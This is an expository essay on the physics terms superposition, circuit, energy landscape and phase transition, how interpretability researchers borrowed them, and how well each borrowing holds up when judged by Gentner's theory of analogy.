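# Physics vocabulary in AI interpretability: superposition, circuits, energy landscapes and phase transitions

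## What the four words mean in physics, and how to judge a borrowed word

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. Researchers describe much of what they find in words that physicists also use, and four come up often: superposition, circuit, energy landscape and phase transition. In physics, each word belongs to a theory with measurable quantities and equations that relate them. Researchers disagree about how much of that theory applies to neural networks. The disagreement matters in practice because a word supports predictions only when it has equations behind it.

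### Neural networks and what researchers look for in them

A neural network is a very large arithmetical formula, arranged as layers of small units. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a unit has weights 0.5 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give a total of 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. Inputs of 3 and 2 give a total of −0.5, so it outputs 0. Without a function whose graph bends, as ReLU's does at zero, a stack of layers could do nothing that a single layer can't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

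A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer's activations, written in order, form a vector. Three units might have activations (0.5, 0, 2), which you can picture as an arrow in three-dimensional space. Layers in a language model have thousands of units, so their vectors have thousands of dimensions, but lengths and angles keep their usual meaning.

Training sets a network's weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error. A language model predicts the next word, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small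 step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of weights in the billions or even trillions, and the number of practice predictions in the trillions. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares the trained network to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around with no idea how it works.

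Researchers can inspect every weight, but they can learn very little from the weights alone. They also record activations and change them to see how the output changes. One technique, which copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another, has helped researchers find where a model stores certain facts. According to Quanta Magazine, however, researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by editing a different part of the network from the one where they had located it, and when they switch off one component, others sometimes perform its function.

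Mechanistic interpretability is the most ambitious branch of the field. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe its aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. The basic pieces of such a specification are features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. Bereska and Gavves call the notion "central yet elusive" and define it more strictly, as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons. A single neuron may respond to pictures of cats and also to pictures of cars, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

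Researchers say that a network holds features in superposition when it represents more features than a layer has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. They use "circuit" for a subgraph of features and the weights between them that carries out some task, and "landscape" for the loss pictured as a height over the space of all possible weights. Many of them describe a sudden change during training as a phase transition.

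### Superposition: adding waves, adding amplitudes

When two stones drop into a pond, their rings spread and cross. At each point, the water's height is the sum of the heights the two rings would have produced separately. The water is higher where two crests meet and flat where a crest meets a trough. Physicists call both effects interference. After crossing, the rings continue unchanged.

The superposition principle is that, in any linear system, the response to a sum of causes is the sum of the responses to each. If F(x) is the response to x, then F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y). Scaling a cause also scales the response by the same factor, which means F(ax) = aF(x). Small ripples follow the principle closely, but a wave breaking on a beach does not.

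Superposition in quantum mechanics is still addition, but the things added are states. Polarized sunglasses, for example, pass light that vibrates vertically and block light that vibrates horizontally. A diagonally polarized photon (a single particle of light) is in a superposition of the two, and its state is 1/√2 times "vertical" plus 1/√2 times "horizontal". The coefficients are called amplitudes. They can be negative or complex, and the square of an amplitude's size gives a probability, so this photon passes through the lens with probability 1/2. If it passes, it comes out vertically polarized.

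Tilting the lens by 45 degrees shows that the photon was not already either vertical or horizontal. If half the photons in a stream were vertical and half horizontal, half would pass the tilted lens. Photons in the superposition all pass when the lens is tilted along their own diagonal, because the amplitudes add before they are squared to give a probability. The two contributions are then 1/2 and 1/2, which sum to 1. When the lens is tilted the other way, they are 1/2 and −1/2, which sum to 0, and no photons pass. Unlike the superposition of pond ripples, quantum superposition involves outcomes governed only by probabilities and measurements that change the state.

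### Circuit: current around a loop

An electrical circuit is a closed path along which charge can flow. In a flashlight, the path runs from the battery through the switch and the bulb and back to the battery, and a break anywhere along it puts out the light. Two laws that Gustav Kirchhoff stated in the 1840s apply to every such circuit. The current into a junction equals the current out, because charge does not pile up there. The voltage changes around any closed loop add up to zero, because a charge that returns to its starting point has the energy it started with.

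When a 9-volt battery is connected to resistors of 100 and 200 ohms in series, the current is 9/300, or 0.03 amperes, and the voltage drops are 3 and 6 volts. Replacing the 200-ohm resistor with an 800-ohm one reduces the current to 0.01 amperes throughout the loop, and the drop across the first resistor falls from 3 volts to 1. A component in an electrical circuit therefore affects the ones before it as well as the ones after it. Circuits of resistors and batteries also obey the superposition principle, but the principle fails if the circuit includes a diode, which lets current through in only one direction.

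### Energy landscape: valleys, hills and heat

A protein is a long chain of smaller molecules that has to fold into a particular shape before it can do its job in a cell. Each arrangement of the chain has an energy. An energy landscape treats each arrangement as a position on a map and its energy as the height of the ground there. The map has thousands of dimensions instead of two, but the comparison still holds. The slope at any point is the force on the molecule, the folded shape sits in a deep valley, and random jostling from heat occasionally carries the chain over a hill.

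Heat also determines how often the molecule visits each place. At equilibrium the probability of an arrangement x with energy E(x) is

p(x) = e^(−E(x)/T) / Z

where T is the temperature in units of energy and Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all arrangements, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, works through the two extremes. At very high temperature all arrangements become equally likely, and as the temperature approaches zero the probability gathers on the lowest points. He also points out that the formula works outside physics. It needs only a number for each state, so in an optimization problem the cost can stand in for the energy.

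Which valley the molecule is likely to occupy depends on the valleys' widths as well as their heights. Suppose a compact shape has a single arrangement at energy 0, and a loose shape has 100 arrangements at energy 1. The compact shape has weight 1, and the loose shape has weight 100 × e^(−1/T). The weights are equal when 1/T = ln 100, at a temperature of about 0.217. Below that temperature the molecule is more likely to be in the deep, narrow valley, and above it in the shallow, wide one. Free energy combines energy and the number of arrangements into one number. For a set of states, it is −T times the logarithm of their total weight, which is 0 for the compact shape and 1 − T ln 100 for the loose one. The molecule is more likely to take the shape with the lower free energy. For the same reason, the proteins in an egg white unfold as the frying pan heats up.

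### Phase transition: what happens when water freezes

Water turns to ice when it is cooled through 0 °C. Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity an experimenter varies. The order parameter is the quantity that distinguishes the phases. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, uses it to sort transitions into two kinds. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. In a continuous transition, it does not jump, though something still changes abruptly, as when a magnet warmed past a critical temperature loses the last of its magnetization. Freezing is first-order because density jumps. Ice is about 8 percent less dense than liquid water, and *Effects of symmetry breaking in finite quantum systems* (2013) gives the density change between crystal and liquid as its example of a jump.

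Ice and water differ more deeply in symmetry than in density. Sethna (1992), in *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology*, explains that most phases differ in symmetry. Water looks the same, on average, after any rotation or shift, while ice is a lattice that only certain rotations and shifts leave unchanged. The difference shows up when one tries to turn one phase into the other gradually. Oil and water won't mix, but Sethna notes that one can pass from oil to water without a sudden change by adding alcohol to the oil and then water to the alcohol, so they are the same phase. One can also pass gradually between liquid water and steam by going around a critical point at high temperature and pressure. There is no such path between ice and liquid water. *Existence of a symmetric bipodal phase in the edge-triangle model* (2022) observes that experiments always run into a sharp change,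 however one varies temperature and pressure.

Kadanoff defines a phase transition as a point where the free energy is singular, meaning that it, or one of its rates of change, jumps or diverges. For a system with finitely many states, the partition function Z is a finite sum of exponentials. This sum is positive and varies smoothly, so its logarithm, and therefore the free energy, varies smoothly too. Such a system cannot have a phase transition in the strict sense, but an infinite one can, because an infinite sum can be singular. Physicists disputed this for a long time. At a meeting in 1937, the audience could not agree whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put it to a vote.

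The two-valley molecule shows how smooth curves approach a jump. If N copies of it can switch only together, the compact form has one arrangement at energy 0 and the loose form has 100^N arrangements at energy N. In real water, each molecule's pull on its neighbors locks them together. With N = 1, warming the system from 1 percent below the balance point to 1 percent above it raises the chance of finding the loose form from 49 percent to 51 percent. With N = 100, the same warming raises it from 1 percent to 99 percent. With N = 1,000, the chance of still finding the compact form after the warming is around two parts in 10²⁰. A glass of water holds something like 10²⁵ molecules, so nobody will ever be able to tell its smooth curve from a jump.

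Philosophers of physics still debate how seriously to take the infinite limit. Kadanoff concludes that phase transitions are partly a product of human imagination, an extrapolation from large bodies to infinite ones. In *Less is Different* (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield accepts the need for the limit but concedes that the general argument for it is not a rigorous theorem, and he mentions efforts to build a theory of transitions in finite systems. In practice, one can still use the definition as a test by checking whether the step narrows as the system grows. A single steep curve from one small system is weak evidence of a phase transition, because smooth curves can also be steep.

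### What makes an analogy good

Analogies have helped physics a great deal, but some have been bad. *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (Gentner, 1980) contrasts the helpful explanation of light by water waves with the misleading habit of thinking of chemical processes as a kind of putrefaction. The psychologist Dedre Gentner later developed the most influential account of what separates helpful analogies from misleading ones.

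Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) observes that overall resemblance is a poor guide to the strength of an analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something, and the fact that both tend to be cylindrical adds nothing to the comparison. In her theory, an analogy pairs objects in a domain people already know, the base, with objects in a domain they want to understand, the target, and then carries statements from the base to the target. People try to keep relations, which are statements that connect two or more objects, and leave behind attributes, which are statements about a single object.

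Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. People carry over "the planet revolves around the sun" but not "the sun is yellow." They also leave out some relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only "more massive than." Gentner explains this by systematicity, her term for people's preference for relations that belong to a connected system. In the solar system, the force between two bodies is F = G m₁m₂/R², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and R is the distance. The same force equals each body's mass times its acceleration, so the lighter body accelerates more, and this helps determine which body orbits the other. For the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the force law and the rest of the system keeps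 its form. People leave out "hotter than" because temperature doesn't appear in these equations.

She supports this with experiments on how people interpret analogies. Subjects wrote down what they thought comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant, and judges sorted the statements into attributes and relations. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same subjects' descriptions of objects did not. Subjects also rated as most apt the analogies for which they had written the most relational content.

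An apt analogy is not necessarily true. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, treats truth as a separate matter and says that the inferences come with no guarantee. They must be structurally consistent and must not contradict what people already know about the target, and they should be relevant to any goal the reasoner has. The article also gives a reason to be wary of analogies that come to mind easily. In a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, people had to argue a case and could draw on a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when the case resembled it on the surface, but 30 percent did when only the underlying relations matched. A sudden drop in a graph may similarly bring freezing water to mind, whether or not anything deeper matches. Expertise helps somewhat, since people who know a field well get better at retrieving cases by structure alone.

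### Three grades of borrowing

We can judge a borrowed scientific term by checking which relations still hold when the new field's objects replace the old ones. Borrowings fall into three grades. In a case of shared equations, the mathematics carries over, and a theorem from the old field is a theorem in the new one under different names. In a partial match, some of the mathematics carries over and some fails, so each inference needs its own check. In a case of name only, none of the mathematics carries over.

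Entropy is the best-documented example of shared equations. Rudolf Clausius introduced the word in the 1860s for a quantity that engineers could compute from heat and temperature. Ludwig Boltzmann later connected it to counting through the formula S = k log W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside and k is a constant. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a communication engineer, wanted to measure how uncertain a receiver is about a message. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* sets out three requirements for such a measure. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely options, it should grow with their number. If someone splits a choice into two successive choices, the uncertainties should add, with the later one weighted by how often it arises. Shannon proved that only H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ meets all three, and he remarked that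 it was the form of entropy in statistical mechanics. If all W arrangements have probability 1/W, the sum comes to K log W, which has the same form as Boltzmann's formula.

In *Energy and Information*, Tribus and McIrvine (1971) report that Shannon told Tribus he had thought of calling his function "information" and then "uncertainty", until the mathematician John von Neumann recommended "entropy". Von Neumann gave two reasons, one of them a joke. The function already had that name in physics, and "no one knows what entropy really is", so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate. Tribus and McIrvine hold that Shannon's entropy and physical entropy are the same function and differ only in the constant K. They give one bit a physical value of k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per degree.

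Bawden and Robinson (2014), in *A few exciting words*, conclude that information is strongly related to entropy but is neither the same thing nor its opposite. They also quote Ingo Müller, who insists that anyone who borrows entropy for another field must also borrow temperature, heat and work. This seems too strong as an objection to Shannon, because his coding theorems follow from the formula and the probabilities, and don't involve temperature. Müller would have a good case against someone who claimed that the entropy of a message must rise with time, as the entropy of a closed physical system does, because that law depends on how physical systems evolve and doesn't follow from the formula alone. The same word can therefore earn different grades for different uses.

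The analogy between Rutherford's atom and the solar system is only partly right. Both have a heavy center and an inverse-square attraction, but electrons don't orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun. Under the electromagnetic theory of Rutherford's day, an electron on a circular path would radiate its energy away and spiral into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second. In the quantum mechanics that followed, electrons have no definite paths at all. It took work beyond the analogy itself to find out which parts of it were right.

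Entropy is also sometimes borrowed in name only. Bawden and Robinson trace its use as a literary and social metaphor for disorder and decline, which involves no probabilities or calculation. The economist Paul Samuelson thought that looking for a social counterpart to the physicist's entropy was the mark of a crank. Shannon had watched his own theory spread into other fields in a similar way. In his 1956 editorial "The Bandwagon", quoted in Noll's *Claude E. Shannon*, he wrote that information theory had "certainly been sold, if not oversold".

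## How the words reached interpretability

Physicists brought "energy" and "phase transition" into neural network research in the 1980s, along with their equations. "Superposition" and "circuit" came by longer routes through psychology, philosophy, neuroscience and cell biology, and physics is only one of their sources. Written records name the people involved in some of these steps, but for others they show only that one group used a word before another did.

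### Superposition: memory traces, word senses and cars

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) called their approach to memory "superpositional" in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*. Psychologists in the early 1980s disagreed about whether people remember general ideas or particular experiences. Posner and Keele had found that people sometimes classify a category's prototype more accurately than the examples they had studied, which suggests that memory keeps some kind of average. Other experiments showed that single events leave lasting effects. McClelland and Rumelhart proposed a network that could account for both findings.

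In their model, each experience leaves a trace by slightly changing the weights, and because all the traces share the same weights, the memory is a composite. After training on many dogs, what most dogs have in common has added up, and some peculiarities of a single dog may survive too. The network changes its weights only to the extent that it still gets a pattern wrong, so the size of each new trace depends on the traces already there. Pond ripples, by contrast, cross without affecting each other. McClelland and Rumelhart were writing about experiences stored in weights, whereas interpretability researchers mostly use "superposition" for features in activations.

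In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the essence of distributed representation is "semantic superposition", meaning that several contents occupy the same space. In a 1991 survey, which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes, he called two concepts superposed if the same resources represent both. He thought this definition covered nearly all the standard examples of distributed representation, whether from the brain, psychology, optics or connectionism (the study of the mind through neural networks).

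The standard example from optics is the hologram. Light from each point of an object spreads over the whole photographic plate, so a broken piece of the plate still shows the whole object, only less sharply. Light waves obey the superposition principle, so van Gelder's usage has some connection to physics. But his definition is much looser, because it requires contents to share resources but not to add. LibreTexts objects that it even fits theories from the camp that connectionists opposed, such as those that represent each concept as a set of features, where "furry" can belong to the sets for both dogs and cats.

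For Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, superposition did mean addition. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector computed from the words that appear near it. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but it gets only one vector. They proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that this vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors the separate senses would have had, and that the weights are the frequencies of the senses. If 60 percent of ties are clothing and 40 percent are drawn matches, then

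v(tie) ≈ 0.6 v(clothing) + 0.4 v(match)

To test this, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words into single made-up words and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With GloVe, a standard embedding method, the average similarity was 0.91 for 1,000 pairs and 0.77 for 30,000. The paper also contains some statistical physics, though not where it uses "superposition". In its model of text, a word w has probability exp(c·v_w)/Z_c in a context c. This is the Boltzmann formula with energy −c·v_w and temperature 1, and the paper calls Z_c by its physics name, the partition function.

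In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the word "superposition" its present use in interpretability. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons detects cars from wheels at the bottom of an image patch and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and no neuron was devoted to cars alone. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell the features apart as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. They explained it geometrically, noting that a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

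*Zoom In* gave no source for the word. Two years later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cited the work of Arora and colleagues as the earliest reference they knew of to superposition in artificial neural networks, although McClelland and Rumelhart had used the word three decades before Arora and colleagues. They described research on polysemantic neurons as a parallel line that arrived at a similar idea. Gabriel Goh worked on both, extending Arora's idea to other kinds of vectors and co-writing *Zoom In*. He may have brought the word with him, but this is a guess, because *Zoom In* doesn't cite Arora.

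In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) answered a recurring question about how superposition relates to distributed representation. He used an example from Simon Thorpe, in which a network has to represent every combination of four colors and four shapes. The network could use 16 neurons, one for each combination, or eight, one for each color and one for each shape. It could also use just four, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns. Olah calls the eight-neuron scheme composition and the four-neuron scheme maximal superposition. Patterns in the four-neuron scheme don't add in any useful way. If 0001 stands for a red circle and 0010 for a blue square, switching on both neurons gives 0011, which stands for something else. This kind of superposition is closer to van Gelder's, in which representations share resources, than to the physical kind, in which waves add. Olah claimed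 no novelty for the distinction and asked readers to send him earlier work he had missed.

### Circuit: wires, nerves and genes

Neuroscientists were using "circuit" by the 1930s. According to *Cajal’s legacy in the digital era*, Rafael Lorente de Nó introduced the idea of local reverberating circuits in 1938. These circuits were loops, as electrical circuits are. In his diagram of the cortex, an incoming fiber excites a large cell and a group of smaller ones, and a branch of the large cell's output carries impulses back to the smaller cells. The psychologist Donald Hebb later used the same idea in his theory of the mind. According to *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó*, he described a group of connected cells as a closed system in which activity could continue after the event that started it had ended.

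The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch drew directly on electrical engineering. *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind* describes how he helped map circuit action in the brain in the 1930s and then took up Claude Shannon's use of logic to analyze electric circuits. Two switches in series act as an AND, passing current only if both are closed, and two in parallel act as an OR, passing it if either is closed. Neurons either fire or don't, so McCulloch could treat them as performing the same kind of logic. The model neuron he published with Walter Pitts in 1943 is an ancestor of the units in today's artificial neural networks.

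Biologists also speak of circuits of genes. The Weizmann Institute credits Uri Alon, one of its professors, with discovering network motifs, patterns of interaction that recur among genes, proteins and cells. In one common motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when both are active. Y takes time to build up, so Z responds only if X stays active long enough. Alon has a doctorate in theoretical physics, according to iBiology's *Uri Alon*. In Hayadan's *An interview with Prof. Uri Alon*, he compares his motifs to those in painting and music, and says they give scientists a language for the basic circuits of the "cellular computer".

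How this language reached interpretability is unusually well documented. Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry told Nick Cammarata about circuit motifs, Cammarata introduced the connection to his colleagues, and the glossary of *Zoom In* credits systems biology for the term. The reference list includes a textbook by Alon, a physicist, so "circuit motif" does draw on a physicist's work, but interpretability took the term from biology. Olah and colleagues also list superposition among their motifs, so a word that reminds many readers of quantum mechanics entered interpretability under a heading from biology.

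There is no similar record of where plain "circuit" came from. The glossary defines it as a subgraph of a neural network and gives no source. Olah and colleagues describe their approach as inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology, so neuroscience is the most likely origin. But they also report circuits that compute AND, OR and XOR, the standard operations of digital electronics, so the word could also have come from there. Whichever field supplied it, circuits in InceptionV1 lack the loop that the word originally implied, because signals run only from earlier layers to later ones.

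### *Zoom In* and the example of the microscope

*Zoom In*, a founding text of mechanistic interpretability, opened a series of posts in March 2020. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) credit Olah with coining the field's name and trace its first public use to that series.

The essay takes its picture of science mainly from biology. Olah and colleagues write that microscopes languished as scientific tools for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. They hoped that patient study of single neurons and weights would lead to a "cellular biology of deep learning". They modeled their three main claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and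 circuits form in different networks.

Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims, but his third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Crystallization is a phase transition, so this was an early case of a comparison with physics misleading a biologist. Olah and colleagues mention the mistake for a different reason, to argue that a bold claim can be worth stating even if it may be false. They called their own three claims speculative and had only anecdotal evidence for the third.

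Physics has a small part in the essay, which includes atomic theory and subatomic particles among its examples of how sciences advanced by looking closer. Its standard of proof, that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, comes from natural science in general and doesn't depend on the word "circuit". A year later, in a 2021 definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, some of the same researchers compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

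### Energy and phase transitions: straight from physics

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a network that stores memories. Its units are either on or off, and he defined an energy that never rises as they update one at a time. The network therefore settles into a valley in this energy landscape, and each stored memory is one of those valleys. If the units start as a damaged version of a memory, the network slides down to the complete one. Hopfield pointed out that his system was mathematically equivalent to the Ising model, the standard simplified model of a magnet. His landscape covers the possible activations of a network with fixed weights, unlike the loss landscape, which covers the possible weights.

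David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added temperature to Hopfield's network in 1985. In their version, units switch on and off at random, with odds that depend on the energy. If the network runs for long enough, it visits each state with the probability given by Boltzmann's formula, so they called it a Boltzmann machine. To train it, they measured how often each pair of connected units was on together when data fixed some of the units, and again when the network ran freely. The difference determines how much to change the weight between the two units. Both this network and Hopfield's share equations with physics.

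Once networks had energies, physicists could look for phase transitions in them with methods they had developed for disordered magnets. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that a Hopfield network's memory fails abruptly when it stores more than about 0.14 patterns per unit. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner showed that a perceptron, a single unit that sorts inputs into two classes, can memorize random labels for up to two examples per weight. Géza Györgyi studied a perceptron that learns from labels supplied by another perceptron, where both have weights that can only be +1 or −1. He found in 1990 that the learner jumps to perfect performance on new examples at about 1.25 training examples per weight. All three calculations let the number of units or weights go to infinity, as the strict definition of a phase transition requires.

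Later researchers have used the vocabulary more freely. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) cite as their sources a standard physics textbook by Landau and Lifshitz and an early review of phase transitions in neural networks by Kinzel. They observe that training time, learning rate or model size may now take the place of temperature, and they treat the coherence of a model's words as an order parameter. Their evidence comes from one network of 3.6 million weights trained on Shakespeare, so it can't show whether the change sharpens as the system grows.

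Elhage and colleagues made their own comparisons with physics in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They reported a "phase diagram", jumps during training that resemble energy levels, and a qualitative similarity to the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a thin layer behave as if they carried fractions of a charge. They also knew the strict definition of a phase transition, and explained in a note on a related mathematical problem that the transition there is a true jump only as the number of dimensions becomes large. When the paper appeared, interpretability researchers had been using the word "superposition" for two years.

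### Physicists at the AI companies

Some of the people who wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* came from physics. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Dario Amodei wrote his doctorate at Princeton, where the physicist William Bialek was one of his advisors. Kaplan, Amodei, Tom Henighan and Sam McCandlish, four of that paper's 16 authors, had also worked on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by about 5 percent if nothing else limits the model. Kaplan and his coauthors compared these laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to individual molecules, and they hoped someone would find the statistical mechanics underlying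 them.

The statement of contributions in *Toy Models* doesn't record who chose the physics words, and it gives little support to the idea that the physicists supplied them. Nelson Elhage discovered the "energy level" jumps, with Nicholas Schiefer and Olah. Olah ran the phase change experiments with help from Elhage, and Martin Wattenberg introduced the theory that went with them. Kaplan's most specific contribution was a way to rewrite the loss by grouping its terms according to how many features are active. Amodei and McCandlish were colleagues of the *Zoom In* team at OpenAI and appear in that paper's acknowledgments, so they could have influenced the vocabulary in conversation, but nobody has documented this. The acknowledgments of *Toy Models* credit Adam Jermyn, a former researcher in computational astrophysics, with coining one term, "virtual neurons", whose noun comes from biology.

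In October 2024 Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hopfield is a physicist, while Hinton studied experimental psychology before he turned to artificial intelligence. The prize recognized the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine, so it supports the claim that physics helped to found the field. It has no bearing on whether "superposition" and "circuit" mean the same thing in interpretability as in physics. It also doesn't establish that "energy" applies to current language models, because most of them learn by gradient descent on a prediction error and don't settle into low-energy states when they answer a question.

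### A rival vocabulary from biology

Interpretability researchers have kept borrowing terms from biology since *Zoom In*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a long study of one of Anthropic's models, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the company called their tools a microscope and compared features to cells. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), George Wang and colleagues mapped the parts of a small model as they formed during training. The map looks a little like an embryo, and they describe its "body plan" and a "spacing fin" that handles runs of blank spaces. Chiang, Huang and Lee had already used the embryology metaphor in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020).

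Wang and his colleagues drew their map of the embryo using susceptibilities, which in statistical physics measure how far an average shifts when something disturbs the system slightly, as when a weak magnetic field acts on a piece of iron. The paper's title uses a biological metaphor, as does *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, but its mathematics is closer to Hopfield's.

### Words that show who belongs

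Researchers may also choose a word because their colleagues use it, as Saphra and Wiegreffe argue about "mechanistic". In its narrow technical sense, the word describes research that finds the causes of a network's behavior inside the network. More broadly, people use it for any study of a model's internals. It can also refer to the work of a community that formed around concerns about AI safety and, until mid-2023, shared most of its results on blogs and forums. Lately the word has spread to interpretability research of every kind.

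Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision. The distinction did not last, and mechanistic researchers are again using methods from the saliency family. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote in a 2022 guide that the community's work "feels distinct" in culture and research taste. He counted copying activations between runs as a mechanistic technique, but did not count the paper he credited for it as mechanistic work. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wondered whether the difference lay mainly in the authors' social network. Linguistically minded researchers had asked similar questions about language models for years, and many of them adopted the label once it attracted students and grants.

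Saphra and Wiegreffe don't discuss the physics words, so applying their argument to those words is an inference, though a plausible one for "superposition". Cognitive scientists already had the term "distributed representation" for a closely related idea, and mathematicians had compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. In 2023 a pseudonymous critic, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, complained that Anthropic should ground its work in that theory and talk to the academics who had spent years on it. The complaint was partly unfair, since Elhage and colleagues had discussed compressed sensing at length and used one of its theorems. Still, a researcher who calls the phenomenon superposition has probably read the line of papers that began with *Zoom In*.

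The argument is weaker for "phase transition". Saphra, who comes from the older community of language researchers, co-wrote the 2024 paper *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which has "phase transitions" in its subtitle.

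## Three views of the borrowed words

A word's origin doesn't settle whether it suits its current use. "Phase transition" came to neural networks directly from physics but may be wrong for many of its current uses, while "circuit" probably came from the life sciences but may still be a useful comparison to wiring. Researchers and critics hold three broad views on the value of the physics words. Some think the physics applies, because a neural network is the kind of system that statistical physicists know how to study. Others treat the words as working names that each paper can define for itself. Still others think borrowed words are misleading. Hardly anyone in the debate writes about these four words in particular. Most write about artificial intelligence as a whole or science in general, so applying their arguments to "superposition" or "circuit" takes an extra step.

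### The physics applies

A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so statistical physicists predict its pressure from averages, which hardly depend on any single molecule. A large language model has billions of weights that interact in complicated ways, and people trained in physics look for averages there too. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) makes the argument in terms of emergence, where a large system has properties its parts lack. For example, a water molecule isn't wet, and no single weight in a language model can translate French. Ganguli, an applied physicist at Stanford, thinks that physicists' long study of wetness, metals and glass has given them tools for this kind of problem. He is writing about intelligence in both brains and machines, and says little about interpretability as a field.

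His example is that large networks usually reach a low loss in training, even though gradient descent only goes downhill and might be expected to get stuck in the first high valley it meets. The explanation Ganguli favors is that almost every level spot high in the landscape is a saddle, with some way down, rather than a valley, where the ground rises in every direction. Suppose, very crudely, that each direction at a level spot curves up or down independently and with equal chance. With two directions, one level spot in four would be a valley. With 100 directions, about one in 10³⁰ would be, and a network has billions of directions. In a real landscape the directions aren't independent, and the odds of finding a valley improve near the bottom. The physicist Giorgio Parisi and his colleagues had already shown how to analyze such landscapes for systems of many particles. Ganguli says only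 that the idea "may play a key role" in explaining why training works.

Physics has also given engineers diffusion models, which now produce much of the world's AI imagery. These models grew out of attempts to reverse the decay of order into disorder described by the second law of thermodynamics. Their designers trained a network to turn noise into a picture. Physical thinking succeeded here in building a system rather than explaining one.

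The most ambitious version of the view appeared in April 2026. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of how networks learn is already taking shape and that it resembles mechanics, the physics of forces and motion. The paper calls this theory "learning mechanics". In physics, forces move objects until they settle where potential energy is lowest. In training, gradients change a network's weights until they settle at a low point of the loss. The 14 authors accept that the systems are very different but expect the two sciences to share methods. Physicists study cases they can solve exactly, such as the hydrogen atom, and simplify others by letting some quantity go to infinity. Deep learning theorists do the same with networks that leave out functions like ReLU and with infinitely wide networks.

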